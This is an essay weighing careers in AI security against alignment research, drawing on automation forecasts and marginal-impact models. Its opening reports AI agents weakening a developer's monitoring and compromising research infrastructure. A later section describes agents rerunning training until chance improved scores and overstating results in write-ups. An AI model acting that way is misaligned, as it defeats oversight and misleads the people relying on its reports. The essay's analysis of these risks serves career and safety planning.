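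People are also hard to replace in decisions about trust, such as what an agent may access and when to shut it down. A misaligned agent would give bad advice on these decisions, and OpenAI has already caught agents weakening its monitoring. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and restored it with many more restrictions. In August, it moved its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for experiments on models of that class fell by a further 59% the following week. A security engineer who recommends such a step has to convince colleagues that the risk justifies the lost research, which takes experience and standing as well as technical skill.

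### What agents can do in research

Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. The new tasks are mostly in software and have checkable answers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changes when the analysis allows for uncertainty about how long people take. But a systematic error in the human times could change the lengths themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the true current figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

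Agents do much worse on the tasks researchers actually give them than in METR's tests. OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. In METR's tests, agents had about the same success rate as in October on tasks roughly ten times as long.

The rate also depends heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but fail 75% of the time on inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. People can therefore still contribute engineering as well as judgement, because an engineer who understands the large systems that run models can do work that agents usually get wrong.

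Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's tests are badly misleading. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, Naam found that estimates extrapolated from those tests were 33 times what OpenAI's internal data implied and 41 times what Google's implied. Naam attributes this to tests favouring tidy tasks with a clear right answer. Some of the gap could also come from real tasks that nobody could have completed as set.

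Two experiments tested agents on open-ended research, where they had to find their own approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. One question, about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

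The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their budget for running models. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

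This evidence comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The main runs used Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the strongest models, though a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered had also been too pessimistic about engineering, expecting the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

In the other experiment, Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results, so the researchers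 had to check everything.

### Does alignment stay with people longer?

Developers can train a model by rewarding right answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI's abilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check. Much alignment research is hard to check, because nobody can look up whether a model has concealed goals, or whether a test would expose them in a more capable model.

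METR's tests included a task very close to alignment work, in which models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. If progress continues at this pace, people may keep this work for only a year or two longer than they keep coding.

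Some alignment research is already as easy to score as coding. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which agents beat human experts at using weaker models to train stronger ones. An alignment researcher who mainly raises a score on a fixed test is therefore at least as exposed to replacement as a security engineer who mainly looks for software flaws. Being able to recognise when a good test result is misleading protects both of them.

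Some security questions also lack checkable answers. Even a hundred failed attacks don't prove that a system has no flaws, although one successful attack proves that it has one. On balance, alignment probably has more work that people will keep doing because it is hard to check, while security has more that they will keep doing because it involves hardware, buildings and other people. Faster chip design or better robots would not help much with vetting staff, but a better way to check alignment research could quickly let AI do a lot of it.

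Work that is hard to automate may also become more urgent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, warns that faster AI research could outpace people's ability to assess risks and develop safeguards. If capabilities research doubles in speed and the hardest part of alignment doesn't, more depends on each person working on that part.

### Junior and senior people

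In both fields, AI so far seems to increase the output of senior people more than that of junior ones. Newcomers have traditionally done well-defined tasks for someone else, and those are the tasks AI agents do best. OpenAI says its agents now meet its standard for an "automated research intern", which can carry out such tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

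Agents aren't necessarily cheaper than interns. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over a five-day week, that is about three times what Anthropic pays a fellow. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, and an agent can start work immediately, but agents need supervision too. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

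AI agents and junior researchers both take up the attention of the same few senior people. A newcomer who sends her supervisor five times as many AI-generated results may worsen the shortage of supervision, but she eases it if she finds the errors herself and passes on only the results that hold up. The ability to catch errors could matter more to an employer than how much code she can write.

Judgment is also harder to acquire if agents do the tasks from which people used to learn it. An engineer learns to recognise a serious flaw partly by repairing many minor ones. This weakens the advice to learn security in an ordinary job first, because there may be fewer such jobs and they may teach less than they once did. Alignment research has the same problem and fewer experienced people to make up for it.

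### The cost of two years of retraining

Someone who began two years of retraining today would finish in December 2028, nine months after OpenAI's target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full automation of AI research less than a year away, while Naam's data suggest that such forecasts are much too early. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster.

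Whether retraining does more good depends partly on how long a person's work will still matter. Suppose an experienced engineer does 1 unit of good a year in her current field and none during two years of retraining. If her work matters for T years, she does T units by staying. If she does m units a year after retraining, she does m × (T − 2) by switching. Switching is better only if m is greater than T ÷ (T − 2).

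| Years in which her work still matters | How much more good a year she must do after switching |
|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | No amount is enough |
| 3 | More than 3 times as much |
| 4 | More than 2 times as much |
| 6 | More than 1.5 times as much |
| 10 | More than 1.25 times as much |

She doesn't know which row applies. If two years and ten years are equally likely, staying does 6 units on average and switching does 4 × m, so she needs to be 1.5 times as productive after switching to break even, the same as if she were sure of six years. A serious chance that little time is left therefore raises the productivity she needs but doesn't rule out retraining. If the next two years matter more than later ones, she needs to be more productive still.

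The calculation favours whichever field she can already work in. This supports 80,000 Hours' advice that experienced security people should apply now, and it is an equally strong reason for an experienced machine-learning researcher to choose alignment. A new graduate gives up less by taking time to train but runs the same risk of finishing too late.

She may also be able to shorten the delay. If agents write most of the code, she can start on small projects sooner and learn what she needs along the way, so two years would be too pessimistic for some people. Agents would help less with the experience needed to lead a security team, which comes from years of dealing with real attackers.

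### Will skill in judging AI's work keep its value?

People who think retraining is still worthwhile can argue that judgement will be useful even if AI does nearly all the other work. Each additional agent produces more results for someone to assess, and a write-up that presents a useless method with confidence is worse than none. In both the AISI primer and OpenAI's September report, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. On this view, someone with two years to retrain would do better to learn to tell good alignment research from bad than to learn to code experiments.

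The main objection is that AI may also learn to judge research. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment found many of the right faults, and developers could use a reliable reviewer to train agents to do better research. But both papers they reviewed deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. Even reviewers that were usually right would pose a particular problem in alignment and containment, because a developer would be relying on one AI to assess whether another is safe. To establish that the reviewer was trustworthy, the developer would need people who could assess the work without its help.

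## A worked comparison, and how far its answer can be trusted

A rough estimate of one person's value in a field is the product of five terms: the risk the field could remove, the share of that risk one more worker would remove, the chance of getting a useful job, how much more the person would contribute than a replacement, and a factor for delay.

V = R × (k ÷ N) × J × C × D

- V is how much the person lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe.
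- R is how much that chance would fall if the field solved its whole problem.
- N is the field's workforce in full-time equivalents, and k describes how easily the field makes progress. One more average worker solves a share k ÷ N of the problem.
- J is the chance that the person gets a job in which she can do this work.
- C is what she contributes beyond what her replacement would have, counting an average worker's output as 1.
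- D is the fraction of the remaining useful time that is left once she has trained.

Suppose R is 10 percentage points, k is 0.1 and N is 50. Then an average worker who is sure of a job, has no replacement and needs no training lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, or 200 in a million.

Nobody has measured R or k for either field, so these values are invented. But a comparison needs only the ratio between the fields. If R were really 1 point in both, every V would fall to a tenth and the ranking would stay the same.

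Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds a similar result for a developer choosing whether to take computing power for safety research from its customers or from research that makes AI more capable. Under one plan in Gan's model, the extra safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts out smaller. The benefit is about twice as large in the first case, but the threshold for deciding who should give up the computing power is the same in both.

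### If each doubling achieves the same amount

The term k ÷ N comes from assuming that each doubling of the workforce solves the same share of the problem. Total progress then grows with k × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the slope of that curve is k ÷ N. With k at 0.1, each doubling solves about 7% of the problem.

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt explains why a research field might behave like this. If the field has as many problems that take 10 to 100 months of work as problems that take 1 to 10 months, and the harder ones are no more valuable, then solving the harder group takes ten times as much work for the same benefit. As evidence, Cotton-Barratt notes that American drug approvals have accumulated at a roughly steady rate while research spending grew exponentially.

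With equal R and k, only the size of the workforce matters:

| Security (FTE) | Alignment (FTE) | Value of one more security worker, relative to one more in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 | 12 times |
| 200 | 690 | 3.5 times |
| 600 | 600 | Equal |

The first row rounds the published counts, and the second adds a guess at how many staff at frontier developers those counts missed.

Equal R and k is a strong assumption. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000 among the problems people usually analyse. Two fields as closely related as these probably differ by much less, but an R × k 12 times as large for alignment would cancel the advantage in the first row. The survey ratings from O'Brien and colleagues can't show how large the difference is, because nobody knows how to convert a score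 from 1 to 5 into a value of k.

The logarithmic curve is also an assumption. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on how impact changes with effort, uses that curve to derive the formula that multiplies scale, tractability and neglectedness. It warns that the neat mathematics can make the formula look true by definition. *Against neglectedness* proposes estimating the curve from a field's own history instead. If progress grows as N^q, where N is the number of workers, one more worker adds (N + 1)^q − N^q.

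With q at one half, progress grows with the square root of the workforce, and security's 12-fold advantage shrinks to about 3.5-fold. AI security is a young field, and Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found this square-root pattern in young fields and a logarithmic one in mature fields. However, Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors rather than progress itself.

One of Cotton-Barratt's examples gives nearly the same curve. It has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. The researchers can't tell which are easy, so they work on all of them at once. Doubling the effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduces the value of the next unit by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 on a logarithmic curve. Cotton-Barratt doubts this is realistic, since work in a field usually raises more questions than it answers.

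Progress can also slow more sharply than a logarithm does. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case in which lines of inquiry vary so widely in promise that later work approaches a ceiling. If the value of the next worker fell in proportion to 1/N^1.5, the 12-fold advantage would become about 42-fold.

### When security pays only after the last gap is closed

All these curves are steepest at the start, so the first people achieve the most. *Concave and convex altruism* points out that some problems are so neglected that one more person achieves little until many others have joined. Security may be one of these problems if an attacker needs only one way in.

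*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves how long complete protection can take when engineers keep finding and repairing flaws. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and each round of testing has a 5% chance of finding any particular one, which engineers then repair for good. After 90 rounds they have closed about 99% of the flaws, but around ten are still open, so an attacker who can find any open flaw would still get in. They need about 225 rounds to be 99% sure that none remain.

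If the system keeps growing, the engineers may never finish. In another version of the model, new kinds of attack keep appearing. The engineers eventually repair each flaw, but at any moment another may be open.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that security removes none of its 10 points of risk until 100 people work on it. If the field has 50 people and only one more will join, that person adds nothing there and would do more good in alignment, however crowded alignment is.

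Nobody knows where such a threshold would be, though, and this changes the result. If it is equally likely to be any number from 51 to 150, the next person has a 1% chance of reaching it, so on average she removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, five times as much as on the logarithmic curve. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 51 to 5,050, she removes 0.002 points on average, a tenth as much as on that curve. So whether a threshold makes her work more or less valuable than the curve implies depends on how far away it probably is.

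How much good one person does also depends on whether others join. If a project needs ten engineers and each would join only if the other nine did, all ten may stay away even though they all think the work is worthwhile. An employer can solve this problem by hiring the whole team, and a funder can solve it by promising to pay once enough people have signed up.

Security work can prevent a theft before every gap is closed if it makes the attacker give up. Majumdar and Chavan also model this. The defender chooses how much to spend, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Suppose an attempt costs $5 million and the weights are worth $100 million to the thief, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 5%. An engineer who lowers that chance from 6% to 4% stops the theft, while one who lowers it from 60% to 40% doesn't deter the thief. But a state that valued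 the weights at $10 billion would try at any chance above 0.05%.

Partial defence can even cost a company more than it saves. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) model a defender who faces 25 threats and an attacker who always uses the cheapest one. If the defender can invest only once and is very unsure which threat is cheapest, the best choice is to protect nothing. If an equally unsure defender can respond after each attack, the best choice is to start with seven defences and add others where attacks show they are needed. Attacks then happen in about 16% of rounds instead of all of them.

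British banks learned in much this way where fraudsters would go next. When they introduced PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose sharply. A bank can absorb such losses while it learns, but a frontier developer can't recall stolen weights, so waiting for the first theft is a much worse plan for the developer. Böhme and Moore also leave out any harm to the public.

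### When success needs both fields

Treating R as fixed for each field ignores how much one field depends on the other. If success requires both alignment and security to succeed, and their chances are independent, the overall chance of success is again a × s, where a is the chance that alignment succeeds and s is the chance that security does.

With a = 0.3 and s = 0.6, the chance of a good outcome is 18%. Raising a by one percentage point adds 0.6 points to that chance, and raising s by one point adds 0.3, so a one-point gain in alignment helps twice as much as the same gain in security.

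The amount of work each point takes still matters. Suppose it takes one person 40 years to raise a by one point and 10 years to raise s by one. Ten years of work then adds 0.15 points through alignment and 0.3 through security, so the next person would do more good in security even though a point of alignment is worth more. In the comparison of 50 workers with 600, with equal k, the dependence cuts security's advantage from 12-fold to 6-fold.

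Containment is different because it can partly substitute for alignment. If either one were enough, and a and c were the chances that alignment and containment work, the chance of success would be 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − c). With a = 0.3 and c = 0.6, that is 72%. Raising a by one percentage point now adds only 0.4 points to the chance of success, because containment would often have been enough anyway, while raising c by one point adds 0.7.

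The same two probabilities, 0.3 and 0.6, therefore favour alignment over protection from theft, but favour containment over alignment if either of those two would be enough on its own. Containment probably falls between these cases, since it may work only for a while and only with weaker models.

### The engineer, the researcher and the graduate

The table applies the formula to the same three people: a security engineer with ten years' experience, an established machine-learning researcher and a new graduate. R is 10 percentage points and k is 0.1 in both fields. Security has 200 people and alignment has 690. Every other number is an illustrative guess, loosely based on the evidence about hiring and mentors, with a plausible range in brackets.

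D is based on the assumption that the work will matter for four more years, with a range from two to eight. Someone who trains for two of the four years has a D of 0.5. The engineer and the researcher each need two years to change fields. The graduate needs one year of training for alignment, or two years in an ordinary security job before she can work on AI security.

| Person and field | J | C | D | V, in a million |
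|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, security | 0.6 (0.3–0.8) | 0.5 (0.1–1) | 1 | 15 (1.5–40) |
| Engineer, alignment | 0.15 (0.05–0.3) | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 0.5 (0–0.75) | 0.33 (0–2.0) |
| Researcher, security | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 0.5 (0–0.75) | 1.5 (0–9.0) |
| Researcher, alignment | 0.6 (0.3–0.8) | 0.5 (0.1–1) | 1 | 4.3 (0.43–12) |
| Graduate, security | 0.15 (0.05–0.3) | 0.2 (0.05–0.5) | 0.5 (0–0.75) | 0.75 (0–5.6) |
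| Graduate, alignment | 0.1 (0.03–0.2) | 0.2 (0.05–0.5) | 0.75 (0.5–0.88) | 0.22 (0.01–1.3) |

The engineer does about 46 times as much good in security as in alignment. Most of that advantage comes from her experience, which makes her 13 times as useful in security before accounting for the size of the workforce. Her ranges for the two fields barely overlap, so alignment comes out ahead only if nearly everything would go badly for her in security and well in alignment.

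The researcher does about three times as much good in alignment, even though the formula assigns an average security worker 3.5 times the value of an average alignment worker. His ranges overlap almost completely, so his result is much less certain than hers.

The graduate's J, C and D happen to multiply to the same number in both fields, because her slower route into security offsets her better chance of eventually finding a job there. Her result therefore depends only on the guesses about the fields.

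80,000 Hours suggests that the choice of problem may be the biggest factor in how much good a career does, but it was comparing problems that can differ a thousandfold. These two fields differ by a factor of three or even twelve, so an experienced person's skills can easily matter more than the choice between them.

### Which inputs reverse the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each number is the person's value in security divided by their value in alignment, so a number above 1 favours security.

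| Change | Engineer | Researcher | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 46 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Workforces of 50 and 600 | 160 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Equal workforces | 13 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Progress grows with the square root of N | 25 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| Alignment could remove five times as much risk | 9.2 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Success needs both fields (a = 0.3, s = 0.6) | 23 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Only two useful years left | Security only | Alignment only | Alignment only |
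| Security pays nothing before a distant threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the changes in the table, only a distant threshold would make alignment the better choice for the engineer. Without it, R × k would have to be 46 times as large for alignment as for security.

The researcher's ranking reverses with the narrower headcounts of 50 and 600. It also reverses if alignment has plenty of good applicants, because he does more good in security once he would contribute less than about 0.17 of an average worker beyond his replacement in alignment. That figure is well within his range for C.

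The graduate's ranking reverses if alignment's R × k is more than 3.5 times security's. Many people in either field would find a difference that large plausible. The time left also matters, because if only two useful years remain, she would finish her ordinary security job just as the work stopped mattering.

Gan's model is similarly sensitive to how a developer divides its computing power. If half goes to capability research, the model recommends taking computing power for safety work from customers, provided customers could quickly use any that capability research later frees. The recommendation reverses when capability research uses more than about 64%. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, which Gan reads as enough to reverse the recommendation. Gan describes the results as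 a scenario built from judgements about risk, and the same is true of the tables here.

The delay factor also has a weakness, because it treats every useful year as equal. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* considers the claim that AI will do most of the relevant safety work shortly before the most dangerous systems arrive, so today's work would matter little. Suppose AI later does the equivalent of 10,000 years of human research. If a year of work today only adds to that total, it adds 0.01%. If it makes all later research 0.1% more effective, perhaps by showing how to check the results, it is worth ten years of research. In the second case, people who can start now have an even greater advantage over those who must retrain.

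### Common mistakes in career estimates

Dividing a guess at the chance that the whole alignment field prevents a disaster by the number of researchers can overstate the value of an additional career. Suppose the chance is 10% and there are 1,000 researchers, for an average of 100 in a million each. If doubling the field from 500 to 1,000 raised the chance by only one percentage point, the next researcher would add about 14 in a million, a seventh of the average. Critics have found published estimates that mistake the average for the marginal value. The error doesn't cancel out in a comparison of two fields, because the gap between average and marginal value depends on how far each field has progressed.

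Cotton-Barratt gives another reason to distrust averages. With averages, research that nobody does today counts as lost forever, but someone would probably do it later. A new researcher's main effect is often to produce a result sooner. This is most valuable when the result arrives just in time to affect a dangerous system, and worth almost nothing if others would have finished well before then.

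C is easy to get wrong too, because the runner-up for the engineer's job may take another job, displacing a third person, and so on. If these moves all stay within one field, that field loses only the weakest person it would have hired, and the engineer should compare herself with that person. Comparing herself with the runner-up would make security look better than it should, because the gaps between one candidate and the next tend to be larger in a small field like security.

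Adding up the benefits of both fields can also count some of them twice, as with the Hugging Face break-in. If a and s again start at 0.3 and 0.6, and an alignment programme raises a to 0.4 while a security programme raises s to 0.7, the chance of success rises from 18% to 28%, a gain of 10 points. Without the alignment programme the chance would have been 21%, a difference of 7 points. Without the security programme it would have been 24%, a difference of 4 points. Adding these differences as separate benefits gives 11 points, one more than the actual gain.

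In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends a method of dividing credit that avoids this. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of what they add over every order in which the contributors could arrive. The alignment programme adds 6 points if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so it gets 6.5. The security programme gets 3.5, and the two shares add up to 10.

The same method treats replaceability differently. In one of Sempere's examples, seven equally qualified people, who would otherwise be idle, apply for a post worth 100 units. By the usual measure, none of them makes any difference, because another would take the job. The Shapley method gives each applicant about 2.4 units and the organisation that created the post almost 86. On that view, someone able to found a new security organisation might do far more good than someone who wins a contested job in an existing one.

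Sempere goes further and argues that people should choose the work that maximises their Shapley value. Suppose twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 units that needs all of them, or work separately on projects worth 10 each. If everyone counts the full 100 as their own contribution, they all choose the joint project and forgo the 200 units they would have produced separately.

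This argument is good for a group deciding together but weaker for a single person whose colleagues have already decided. If nineteen people are certain to wait for her, joining them does add 100. The security engineer usually decides after most others have chosen, so she should estimate the difference she would make and leave the division of credit to a funder comparing whole programmes.

### Spreading people across both fields

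Security could be the better field for the next person without being the better field for everyone who follows. On the logarithmic curve, the ideal split of workers between the two fields is proportional to each field's R × k. Suppose alignment's R × k is three times security's, security has 200 workers and alignment has 690, and 100 new people could do either job equally well. The ideal split of the resulting 990 workers is about 248 in security and 742 in alignment, which sends 48 of the newcomers to security and 52 to alignment. The first newcomer would do slightly more good in security, but sending all 100 there would overshoot the ideal split.

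If R × k were equal for the two fields, then under the same rule all 100 people would go to security, and so would the next few hundred. So diminishing returns alone don't always justify splitting people between the fields.

In *We can do better than argmax*, Gavin Leech develops an idea of Jan Kulveit's and gives several other reasons for spreading people across fields. Mentors can supervise only so many newcomers at once. Most people will fit any single field badly. A community that puts everyone into the field it ranks highest also learns nothing about the others, and may never discover that its ranking was wrong.

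The estimate for whichever field looks better is also likely to be too high. Suppose two fields each have a true value of 10, and each estimate is randomly either 3 too high or 3 too low. The higher of the two estimates will be 13 three times out of four, and will average 11.5. This effect grows when people compare more fields or use rougher estimates. It is a reason for caution about the 12-fold figure, which became prominent partly because it is so striking.

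Leech suggests a rule called softmax, which assigns most people to the top option and some to the second and third. Someone choosing restaurants this way might go to the best one 70% of the time and the second best 20%. As people learn more, they shift further towards the best.

The rule doesn't set the percentages, and people who knew each field's curve could calculate a better split directly. Leech accepts that perfectly coordinated people with all the necessary knowledge would do well without the rule, but thinks real people rely on rankings from a few central advisers and follow them too closely. One commenter on the essay agreed with the theory but worried that readers would take it as a reason to leave alignment, which the commenter thought had too few people, especially talented ones. Leech replied that he and Kulveit spent most of their time on AI.

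One person can't divide her career between fields the way a community divides its people. But she can treat the community's mix as a reason to give more weight to her own advantages, because a field that is second best on average still needs the people who suit it best. Leech also warns against switching whenever the ranking changes, having seen some people lose years that way. For the researcher, a revised headcount is enough to reverse the ranking, but two years of retraining would use up half of the four useful years the table assumes.
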